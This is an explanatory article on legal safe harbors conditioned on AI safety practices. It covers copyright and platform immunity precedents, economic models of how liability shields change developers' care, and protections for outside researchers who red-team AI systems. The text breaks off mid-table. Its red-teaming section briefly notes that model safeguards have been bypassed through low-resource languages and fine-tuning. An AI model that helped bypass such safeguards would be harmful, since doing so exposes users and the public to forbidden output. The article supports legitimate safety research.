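# Legal safe harbors conditioned on AI safety practices

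## What a conditional safe harbor is

A conditional safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a person from a specified legal risk if that person meets certain conditions. Tax, securities and copyright law have long contained such rules. In AI policy, the conditions are safety practices, and the rule protects companies that develop AI systems, businesses that deploy them, or researchers who test them. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several versions. One protects researchers from lawsuits when they look for flaws in good faith. Another gives a developer a defense in court if it follows a published standard or holds a certificate from an independent body. A third protects companies that report accidents. A fourth is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time and on conditions.

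In each version, legislators offer to remove a legal threat that someone already faces in return for conduct that the legislators want but have not required.

### The risks that a safe harbor removes

In most American lawsuits over accidental harm, the plaintiff has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. A defendant that took reasonable care owes nothing, however bad the outcome. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for certain kinds of harm even if it did everything right. American courts apply roughly this rule to products that left the factory with a defect.

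Neither rule fits AI neatly. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) points out that courts apply negligence or even strict liability when a defective product causes a death, but generally demand more when words cause it, and often ask what the speaker knew or intended. A language model has no intentions, so for some harmful output there may be nobody to hold liable. The paper proposes an objective test for false speech, a modified form of negligence that asks whether the company designed its system with standard precautions, and a safe harbor for companies that follow agreed best practices.

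Fines work differently. A regulator or a state attorney general can seek one for breach of a rule even if the breach hurt nobody, and the sums can mount by the day. Section 231 of the Communications Act, which follows the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* in the statute book, dealt with commercial web material harmful to minors. It set a fine of up to $50,000 for each violation and, for intentional ones, counted every day as a new violation. (Courts blocked that law before anyone could enforce it.)

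Outside researchers face other risks. Anyone who uses a commercial AI model accepts the company's terms of service, which are a contract, and a tester who deliberately provokes forbidden output may breach it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who fear account suspensions or legal reprisal for good-faith safety work. Testers may also risk criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. It can be hard to tell whether a paying user is still authorized while running a test the company has forbidden.

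The alternative to a conditional safe harbor is a mandate, a safety duty that is backed by penalties and applies whether or not the party wants anything in return. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent (Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues, 2025, *Section 230 Legislation Tracker*). A platform can decline a conditional safe harbor and defend itself in court without that protection, but it cannot escape a mandate by giving up a legal benefit.

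### Five pieces

Any conditional safe harbor comes apart into the same five pieces: the baseline exposure, the condition, the proof, the benefit and the forfeiting event.

The baseline exposure is the set of lawsuits, fines or prosecutions that a person would face without the safe harbor. It is easy to overlook because it usually comes from a different statute or from judges' past decisions. It also limits how much the safe harbor can change behavior, since people won't act differently to avoid a risk they don't face. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), a brief for the US Congress, explains that removing an immunity does not by itself create liability, because some other law must forbid the conduct and a plaintiff must bring a good case under it.

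The condition is the safety practice, which a legislature can define as a specific act, such as removing a file, or as a standard, such as having a "reasonable" policy. A specific act is easier to check, but a standard is harder to meet with paperwork alone.

Someone then has to show that the protected party met the condition. An agency or a private certifier might check beforehand, or a judge might check after something has gone wrong. For AI researchers and auditors, Brundage and colleagues favor requiring the protected party to show that it followed the conditions, but only if a dispute arises. This avoids an approval process, but researchers cannot be certain they are protected when they start work.

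The benefit is what the person gets in return, and the forfeiting event is whatever ends it, such as a missed deadline, a false statement to the certifier, or a change to the product after the inspection. Drafters have to decide whether a single lapse removes the protection for one claim or for every claim, and whether a court may treat the lapse as evidence of fault.

### How much protection

Benefits come in forms of very different strength. The table runs roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

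| Form of benefit | What the protected party gets | What it still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The court dismisses the claim at the outset | An argument over whether the immunity covers the case |
| Damages cap | The plaintiff can win, but only up to a fixed sum | A full trial, and payment up to the cap |
| Affirmative defense | The claim fails if the defendant proves that it met the condition, even if the violation or harm occurred | The cost of the lawsuit and the burden of proof |
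| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from a favorable conclusion, such as that the company took reasonable care | Evidence from the other side that disproves it |
| Reduced fine | The regulator or judge lowers the penalty | A finding of violation, and any private lawsuits |
| Permission | Otherwise forbidden conduct becomes lawful, within limits | Liability for harm, unless the law also removes that |

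The order is only rough, because the value of a protection depends on its terms as much as its form. Suppose a developer faces a $100 million claim that it would otherwise lose. An affirmative defense with an even chance of success reduces its expected loss to $50 million, before legal costs. A damages cap would be worth far more than that defense if set at $5 million, but far less if set at $80 million. Permission comes last because it tends to cover a narrow activity, but it may be worth more than any other form to someone who cannot lawfully begin work without it.

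Section 231 is an example of an affirmative defense tied to a safety practice. A website operator could defeat a prosecution by showing that it had restricted minors' access in good faith, for instance by requiring a credit card or an adult access code.

Whether a law grants an immunity or only a defense determines whether a company has to go through the exchange of documents and the questioning of witnesses, which account for much of the cost of a lawsuit. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, report that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in August 2026 that Section 230 is only a defense against liability and gives no immunity from being sued. Masnick, who defends the statute, argues that its real value lay in ending bad cases as early as possible. Earlier practice partly supports him. Brannon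 and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, cite a study of federal decisions up to 2009 in which nearly every ruling on the statute came before trial.

### Section 512: protection with a condition

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects internet companies from liability for their users' copyright infringement. Copyright owners had feared mass copying online, and the companies had worried about lawsuits over what their customers did. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls the outcome a "grand bargain" in which the companies get this protection in return for cooperating with copyright owners.

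Without the safe harbor, a party can face secondary liability, which means a court holds it responsible for someone else's copyright infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a plaintiff can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, without proving any actual loss.

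The U.S. Code's *Limitations on liability relating to material online* sets several conditions on the safe harbor for companies that store users' files. The company must register an agent to receive complaints. It does not have to search for infringement, but it must quickly remove or block material when it receives a proper notice or learns of the infringement some other way. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers.

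No agency certifies a host in advance. When a copyright owner sues, the host produces its policy and takedown records, and the court decides whether they are good enough. If they are, the host owes no damages, costs or attorneys' fees, though the court can still issue a few narrow kinds of order, such as one to close an infringer's account. The host is also protected if a customer sues over a mistaken removal, as long as it tells the customer about the removal and restores the material 10 to 14 business days after a valid objection. It does not have to restore the material if the complainant has gone to court by then.

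Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of customers, lost the safe harbor when a federal appeals court held that it had no reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers. Cox carried traffic and did not store the files, so it had nothing to take down, but the repeat-infringer condition still applied. A monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of apparent infringement on its network, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). In a later case over the same period, a jury awarded a group of music companies $1 billion.

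Missing the condition was not itself a violation, though. Under Section 512, failing to qualify must not count against a company's other defenses, so a company that loses the safe harbor is in the same legal position as if the safe harbor did not exist. Plaintiffs sometimes argue otherwise. *Observations on Cox v. Sony* describes two cases in which they claimed that a library must be infringing because it fell outside the copyright exception for libraries, which does not follow.

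### Section 230: protection mostly without one

Two years earlier, Congress had dealt with a similar problem in almost the opposite way. Defamation law at the time exposed online services that moderated their message boards to more liability than services that did nothing. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe like a newsstand, liable for a user's defamatory post only if it knew or had reason to know of it. In 1995 a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, like a newspaper, liable as though it had written the post itself, because Prodigy screened its boards with software and volunteers who could delete posts.

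Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, removed that penalty. One provision protects services that take down objectionable material in good faith. Another, which courts have read far more broadly, says that a service shall not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of what someone else has posted. To use the second provision, a defendant must show that it provides or uses an online service, that the plaintiff seeks to hold it liable as a publisher, and that the content came from somebody else. None of these requirements concerns safety, and although the statute requires services to tell new customers that parental-control tools exist, its text does not make the protection depend on doing so.

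Kenneth Zeran's case against America Online shows how little Section 230 requires of a service. An anonymous user of America Online advertised T-shirts celebrating the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and gave Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran received threats and told the company, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one replaced it. He sued, arguing that the company had a duty to act once it had notice, and lost in 1997. The court read Section 230 as protecting the company regardless of notice, whereas under Section 512 notice triggers the condition a service must meet to keep its protection.

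Services therefore rarely lose the protection. A service loses it when it helps create the unlawful content, and there are exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and some sex-trafficking claims. The first limit is a serious concern for AI companies. Henderson and colleagues argue that a system that copies other people's words verbatim might keep the protection, while one trained to write safer answers might lose it because the words are partly the developer's own. That would discourage safety training, much as the ruling against Prodigy discouraged moderation.

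Members of Congress have tried to add the missing condition. Vinals Musquera and colleagues list the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, a 2024 bill that would have let a platform keep the broad protection only if it had reasonable processes against cyberstalking and fake intimate images, including removal within 24 hours. The bill did not pass. A 2026 resolution in the California State Assembly supported a proposal to end Section 230 altogether over two years, to push technology companies to negotiate a narrower replacement.

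### Bundling and unbundling

Bundling means making a legal benefit available only together with a safety condition, as Section 512 does but the main provision of Section 230 does not. Unbundling is a legal change after which the benefit no longer depends on the safety practice or no longer rewards it. A legislature can do this openly by granting the protection to everyone. It can also happen while the text of the safe harbor stays the same, if the baseline exposure shrinks until there is nothing left to protect against.

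That second route worried two justices when the Cox case reached the Supreme Court. On March 25, 2026, the Court threw out the verdict. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowingly keeping infringers as customers is not enough. The music companies objected that this rule would leave the safe harbor with no effect. The majority replied that Section 512 only supplies defenses and never created liability. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wrote that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to keep meeting the safe harbor's conditions.

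That prediction may prove too strong for some companies. The ruling did not change vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that applies to a business that profits directly from infringement it could stop. Cox was not vicariously liable because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did, but a platform that earns money from the infringing material itself might be. Still, an ordinary internet provider has lost most of its reason to comply with Section 512's conditions, even though the decision did not change them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could respond by changing the incentives or by making some of the conditions mandatory.

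The same two questions arise for AI. The first is whether tying legal protection to safety practices improves developers' safety more than a mandate would, given that developers can decline the offer. The second is what happens to the safety practices if a court or legislature separates them from the protection.

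## How the exchange changes a developer's incentives

Economists who study accident law usually start by assuming that a company spends money on safety only as long as the spending saves it at least as much elsewhere. Real companies also care about their reputations and their staff, but this assumption helps isolate the effect of a liability shield, a rule that removes or limits a developer's duty to pay for harm.

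The developer chooses a level of care x, at a cost of c(x). An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as care rises, and does harm worth H. Victims recover a share of that harm in court, written λ (lambda), which runs from 0 to 1. Without a safe harbor, the developer picks the level of care that makes this total smallest:

c(x) + λp(x)H

The formula assumes strict liability, so the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Society bears the whole harm no matter who pays, so the best level of care for society minimizes c(x) + p(x)H. When λ is 1, the developer prefers that same level of care, and as λ falls, it prefers less.

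Suppose the legislature offers a full shield to any developer that meets a safety standard s. The developer can pay c(s) to comply and owe nothing after an accident. It accepts if c(s) is no more than the lowest total cost it could achieve without the shield. Accepting makes the developer safer only if s demands more care than it would have taken without the shield. If s demands less, the developer can save money by reducing its care to s.

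### A worked example

Suppose an accident would do $1,000 million of harm, and a developer has three options. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Risk of accident | Expected harm | Developer's total at λ = 1 | Developer's total at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Standard | 10 | 2% | 20 | 30 | 16 |
| Extra | 14 | 1.5% | 15 | 29 | 18.5 |

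If victims recover all their losses, the developer chooses extra care, which is also best for society. A full shield for standard care is then harmful because it lets the developer pay $10 million instead of $29 million by dropping to standard care, which raises the risk of an accident from 1.5% to 2%.

If victims recover only 30% of the harm, the developer takes no care, because $12 million in expected damages is less than the cost of either precaution plus the liability that would remain. The same shield helps in this case, because standard care with no liability costs $10 million, so the developer takes it and the risk halves.

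Working through every value of λ gives four ranges.

| Share of harm recovered | Care without the shield | Care with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | None | None |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | None | Standard |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Standard | Standard |
| Above 0.8 | Extra | Standard |

Below 0.25, the developer ignores the shield because it expects to pay less than $10 million in damages. Between 0.5 and 0.8, it accepts the shield and changes nothing, so victims lose their compensation and get no added safety in return. The shield makes developers safer only between 0.25 and 0.5.

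The shield is also worth least to those developers. At λ = 0.3 it saves the company $2 million, and at λ = 1 it saves $19 million. A legislature that judged the offer by how many companies took it up, or how hard they lobbied for it, could easily conclude that a harmful shield was a success. Medicine, aviation and cybersecurity offer some evidence on whether companies cut back like this.

### A mandate for the same standard

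Suppose the legislature instead requires standard care, fines developers that skip it, and leaves victims' claims intact. At λ = 0.3, standard care costs the developer $4 million more than no care ($16 million against $12 million), so an expected penalty above $4 million is enough to make the developer take standard care. If the regulator catches one violator in ten, the fine has to exceed $40 million. At λ = 1, the developer was already taking extra care, and it continues to because it still has to pay for accidents.

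In this example, the mandate has the same effect as the shield at λ = 0.3 and avoids the shield's loss at λ = 1. It can also get developers that would ignore the shield to take standard care. At λ = 0.2, for instance, an expected penalty above $6 million is enough. Adding the shield to the mandate would make matters worse, because the developer at λ = 1 would again drop from extra care to standard care.

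But the mandate needs a regulator that can find violations. A shield gives the developer its own reason to collect and present the evidence, which matters if the regulator has few inspectors or little technical knowledge. If the expected penalty at λ = 0.3 were only $1 million, the shield would still work, but the mandate would have no effect.

### Why liability alone leaves too little care

The case for any intervention depends on λ being below 1. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gave two reasons to expect this. A company may not have enough money to pay for the harm it does, and nobody may sue it. Lawsuits are unlikely when the harm is hard to trace, appears only years later, or is spread across so many victims that none finds it worthwhile to sue. In Shavell's model, a company with assets y and a probability q of being sued takes as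 much care as if the harm were q times the smaller of H and y. A developer with $400 million in assets and a 75% chance of being sued over a $1,000 million accident would expect to pay $300 million, which gives the λ of 0.3 in the example.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) looked more closely at companies that cannot pay all the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. This affects whether companies start risky projects as well as how carefully they run them. In one example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on its safety.

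Insurance does not necessarily fix the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so many such people would rationally go without. The law could require them to buy it, which leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and price accordingly. Otherwise, compulsory insurance may reduce care, since a fully insured company no longer has even its own assets at risk.

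Even a solvent defendant that always gets sued may not pay for all the harm it causes, because money does not fully compensate a person for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* argues that the best policy in such cases may combine a safety rule with negligence liability.

In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator does not know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all companies. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. Companies know their own risks better, and liability gives them an incentive to act on that knowledge, but the incentive is too weak. When both the standard and liability apply, each company takes either the care the standard requires or the care that the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile, whichever is greater.

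Shavell illustrates this with parties whose accidents would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator relies on a safety rule alone, the best rule requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. If parties can also be sued, and each has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best required amount falls to $70. This requirement affects only parties that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, since the rest spend more anyway because they might have to pay damages. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, liability is too weak to add anything, and the best required amount returns to $86.12.

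A full shield would undo this combination. Any party that spent $70 would owe nothing, so the most dangerous parties would lose their reason to spend more. Shavell observed that complying with a regulation does not generally make a company immune from suit, and took this as a sign that actual law roughly follows the model.

### Negligence and the uncertainty of courts

The negligence rule already works something like a conditional safe harbor, with reasonable care as the condition. Shavell found that it gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because enough care removes their liability altogether. Under strict liability, more care only makes an accident less likely.

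A shield can improve safety less when courts already work well. If courts in the worked example always define reasonable care as extra care, the developer can spend $14 million on extra care and owe nothing. This is cheaper than taking no care whenever λ is above 0.35, whereas under strict liability the developer took extra care only when λ was above 0.8. A shield for standard care would then improve safety only when λ is between 0.25 and 0.35, and would reduce it at all higher values.

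Real courts are less predictable. A developer choosing its safety tests today cannot know what a jury will call reasonable years later. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1990, studied what this uncertainty does to care. Their company can always pay and its victims always sue, so neither of Shavell's problems arises. It does not know where the court will draw the line, however. If A(x) is the expected accident cost and R(x) is the probability that the court will demand more care than x, the company minimizes:

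c(x) + R(x)A(x)

Extra care now reduces the company's expected accident costs and improves its odds of winning in court. Weighing these benefits against the cost of care can lead the company to take more or less care than is ideal, even if courts require the ideal level on average. When the company is only slightly unsure what courts will require, a little more care greatly improves its odds, so it takes too much. When it has very little idea what they will require, a little more care barely changes its odds, and it takes too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with great uncertainty, in contrast to car accidents, where the precedents are well established. Advanced AI looks much more like genetic engineering did in 1987.

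*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* adds a mandatory safety standard to its model of liability. In the model, this always increases care, because the company learns that no court will accept less than the standard. More care helps only if the company was taking too little. When it does help, the regulator should generally set the standard below the ideal level of care, since the threat of a lawsuit will push the company the rest of the way. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) treated its central claim as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument.

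The result depends on Kolstad and colleagues' explicit assumption that courts do not accept compliance with a regulation as a complete defense. A full shield makes compliance a complete defense. This removes the uncertainty, which companies value, but it also removes the threat of lawsuits that would push a compliant company past the standard. A regulator can therefore set a mandate somewhat low if liability stays in place, but a standard that confers a full shield has to be set at the right level, because most companies will do exactly what it requires.

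### Costs of proof and partial shields

So far the developer has paid only for the care itself. It may also have to pay auditors, keep records and hire lawyers to show that it met the standard. In the example, any such cost above $2 million makes the shield worthless to the developer at λ = 0.3. At a cost of $10 million no developer becomes safer because of the shield. All those that would have taken no care stay away, while those at λ = 1 still accept it and cut back. (A condition that requires a company to report its own accidents adds another cost, since the report may attract lawsuits.)

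Administrative cost also depends on when developers must prove compliance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists this cost among four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability has an advantage here because the legal system spends money only after harm has occurred. A safe harbor keeps much of this advantage if a court examines compliance after an accident, but loses most of it if every developer needs a certificate in advance.

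Legislatures can also offer partial protection, such as an affirmative defense for standard care that might fail at trial. But no single success rate for the defense gives both developers the right incentive. The developer at λ = 0.3 will take standard care only if the defense has more than a two-in-three chance of success, while the developer at λ = 1 will drop from extra care to standard care unless that chance is below 20%.

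A rebuttable presumption can do better if the plaintiff's chance of overcoming it depends on what the developer did beyond the standard. Suppose plaintiffs overcome it in a quarter of cases against a developer that took standard care, but never against one that took extra care. At λ = 0.3, standard care costs the developer $11.5 million including expected damages, and doing nothing costs $12 million, so the developer moves from doing nothing to standard care. At λ = 1, standard care costs $15 million and extra care costs $14 million, so the developer continues to take extra care. This approach requires judges and juries who can tell the two levels of care apart, and it brings back some of the uncertainty that the shield was supposed to remove.

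A cap on damages is simpler but less targeted. The developer with λ = 0.3 would accept standard care in return for any cap below $100 million, but the same cap would lead the developer with λ = 1 to give up extra care. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the US nuclear industry's liability for accidents at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, see this as a model for persuading AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, but point out that capping the payment does not limit the damage an accident could do.

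Another approach is to withdraw the protection when the harm is very large. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from claims over users' misuse of their models and suggests, as one option, covering only incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. The $1,000 million accident in the example would not be protected if the harm were all property damage, so a developer at λ = 1 would still have a reason to take extra care against it. Developers that could never pay for such an accident would still ignore the risk, though their precautions against smaller accidents might also reduce it.

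### Shields that encourage activity

The formal case for a full shield depends more on how many companies enter a field than on how careful they are. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) models courts that sometimes mistakenly hold a company with a safe design liable for omitting precautions it never needed. Some companies therefore stay out of the market, and the public loses if their products would have been worth more to society than to the companies themselves. A regulator that examines designs in advance can protect the safe ones from this risk, but regulators also make mistakes, so some unsafe designs will be protected too.

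Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that a full shield from liability is the best policy if the activity is so valuable that even a company that wrongly skips precautions does more good than harm. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages but not remove them, which discourages some of the unsafe companies without driving out the safe ones. They suggest that a full shield might suit certain drugs with very high social benefits, but not cars or airplanes.

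In the worked example, suppose a developer at λ = 1 expects to earn $25 million from a new product. Without the shield, the developer won't launch it, because the cheapest option costs $29 million. With the shield, the developer pays $10 million and launches. Society then bears $30 million in care and expected harm. If the product is worth $60 million to society as a whole, society gains $30 million, even though the developer takes less than the ideal amount of care. If the product is worth $28 million, society loses $2 million.

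For AI, the argument therefore depends on how much of a system's value goes to people other than its developer, and on whether a carelessly built system would still be worth having. The second condition is hard to meet where the possible harm is catastrophic. The argument also applies poorly to companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause, because such companies, like Shavell's utility, already have too much reason to go ahead.

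### Care that no standard captures

In practice, extra care may consist of an engineer following up a strange test result, or a manager delaying a release because the team is uneasy. A developer can't buy this as directly as the example's $14 million suggests. A standard can require a company to run a test and keep the results, but it can hardly specify how curious the staff should be about them. Liability encourages both kinds of care, because the company pays for the accident whatever caused it. Once a shield depends only on care that an auditor can check, a company with a limited safety budget has a reason to move money from unlisted precautions to listed ones. Safety could then fall even if the company met a standard it had not met before.

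Standards also go out of date. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner in breach of the duty of care because the tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one at the time, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A shield based on the industry's usual practice would have protected the owner and given other owners less reason to buy radios. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can already influence what a court considers reasonable. A developer that follows one may therefore get some legal benefit without a shield, and the court can still require more.

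### Developers in a chain

Most of this theory concerns a single company, but often one company trains a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled this arrangement as a game between a "generalist" and a "specialist". A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the generalist builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist either improves it or withdraws from the deal. A safer product earns more, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

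In the simplest version of the model, the product earns revenue equal to its safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation and an even split of revenue, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each company's payoff is 0.1875.

If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below the product's existing level, the generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 however unsafe the model is when it arrives. If the split stays even, the generalist invests nothing and its payoff rises to 0.245. The specialist makes the entire safety investment and barely breaks even, and safety falls to 0.49. By the paper's formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product exactly as safe as the rule requires, so a weaker rule in that range reduces safety more. A minimum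 of 0.38 would cut it by almost a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple type, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire like this, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the minimum was just below the level the companies would have reached without it.

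Rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist must bring it to 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not reach this outcome without a binding rule. Once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75, which would raise its own payoff to 0.3125 and cut the generalist's to 0.125. The generalist would foresee this and invest less. A binding rule lets each company rely on the other, so both would be willing to pay something for it.

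A supplier can also pass the cost of liability on to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines laws that make the company supplying the model liable for accidents. Liability gives companies a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also reduces their profits and so limits what they can invest. In one case, the supplier charges its customers higher access fees, and safety stays the same. Shielding the supplier from liability in that case would presumably lower the fees without affecting safety.

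The game that Laufer and colleagues analyze has no accidents, courts, damages or shields. Its rules are minimums with strict penalties, which a company can avoid only by leaving the market, whereas a company can turn down a shield and stay. For a shield to work as the same kind of commitment, the specialist would have to lose more by forfeiting it than the 0.0625 it gains by stopping early. The backfiring result may carry over more easily. If a state offered a shield only to businesses that deploy AI, and nearly all of them met its condition, the company that trained the model might leave more of the safety work to those businesses.

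## Protection for researchers who test AI systems

People outside the AI companies have found many of the flaws in their products. For example, they have shown that some chatbots' safeguards failed when users wrote in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove safeguards by training a model further on their own examples. Unlike the liability shields in the last section, a safe harbor for these testers does not change the developer's duty to pay for harm. It may raise the damages a developer expects to pay, since a victim can cite a published flaw in court.

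Much of the risk to testers comes from contracts that the developers wrote, so developers could remove it without waiting for a legislature.

### What an outside tester risks

Later work on this subject builds on a proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully.) They started with the most ordinary risk, losing an account. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing public-interest research, and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. One of the paper's authors, the artist Reid Southen, had helped show that Midjourney's images could closely copy existing works. The company suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Replacing lost accounts can cost hundreds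 of dollars, and some bans extend to the user's credit card and email address. Researchers often need the same account for other projects, so one suspension can stop several projects.

A company can also sue for breach of its terms of service. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

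The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the statute by holding that people who are entitled to information on a computer do not violate it merely by obtaining that information for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps a paying user who only types prompts, but its effect is less clear for a tester who gets a model to reveal something its developer tried to block. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed by arguing that the newspaper's prompting of its model for research amounted to hacking.

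Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright covers software, so a company might sue a tester who gets around a login or a filter. Willful violations for profit can be crimes.

### A legal promise and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The company agrees to treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, not to bring claims under Section 1201, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

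These two federal statutes both depend on permission. A company that owns both the system and its software can give that permission in advance, so a private promise can affect how the statutes apply.

The second commitment, the technical safe harbor, covers account suspensions, which a company can impose without going to court. The company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, to let suspended researchers appeal, and to reinstate those it suspended wrongly. It also promises not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. The technical safe harbor is weaker than the first commitment because a company can make reasonable efforts and still shut out a researcher by mistake. Automated monitoring has difficulty distinguishing a tester who is trying to break a model from an attacker.

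The paper offers two ways to tell research from misuse. A company could let universities, nonprofits or a government research program decide who gets access, through accounts the company can trace to them. Those organizations would answer for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could register their projects in advance, giving their affiliation, their timeline and the usage rules they expect to break. When the company's monitoring system flagged an account, the company would check whether the activity matched the plan. A researcher who lost access anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within about 30 days.

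In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to testing and promptly report what they found. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service, destroy data or harm users, and anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. Within those limits, they could study any behavior that the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation.

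The 90-day rule comes from computer security, where the company uses the time to write a patch, and it fits some AI flaws badly. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines as reproducible flaws that attackers could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. Most of the problems Transluce looks for fall into a separate category, behavioral flaws, such as patterns that make a system unreliable or bad for its users' wellbeing. If a flaw has no specific fix, a long delay keeps the public uninformed while the company can do little with the time.

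### Who judges good faith

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a shorter version of the proposal, warns that such clauses could deter legitimate work. Longpre and colleagues say that removing these clauses is the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

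If a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers but decides for itself who acted in good faith, it has a conflict of interest, because it has the most reason to allege bad faith when the findings embarrass it most. Researchers also can't predict the company's decision when they start, so they can rely on the promise only for work that the company would have tolerated anyway. Under the proposed safe harbor, a company would publish its conditions, and researchers would have to justify their conduct in court if the company sued.

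Longpre and colleagues use this after-the-fact test to answer the objection that criminals will call themselves researchers. Protection depends on what a person did, not on who they are, an idea the paper takes from a 2022 proposal for research on social media. Someone who stole users' data or sold a flaw to attackers would not meet the conditions and would be as liable as before.

This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions. A company that suspects a user of extracting instructions for a weapon wants to end the session immediately, and a finding of bad faith months later would not undo the disclosure. Someone prepared to use the instructions is also unlikely to worry about a civil claim. Registration in advance would help, but under the paper's sketch the company would ask whether the account belonged to a recognized academic or research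 institution, a test Southen might not have passed. Longpre and colleagues concede that others may weigh the risk of misuse differently and that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

### What the companies offered

The same paper compared the policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024.

| Company | Protection from legal action | Explained its enforcement decisions | Offered an appeal |
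|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, with some ambiguity | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No |
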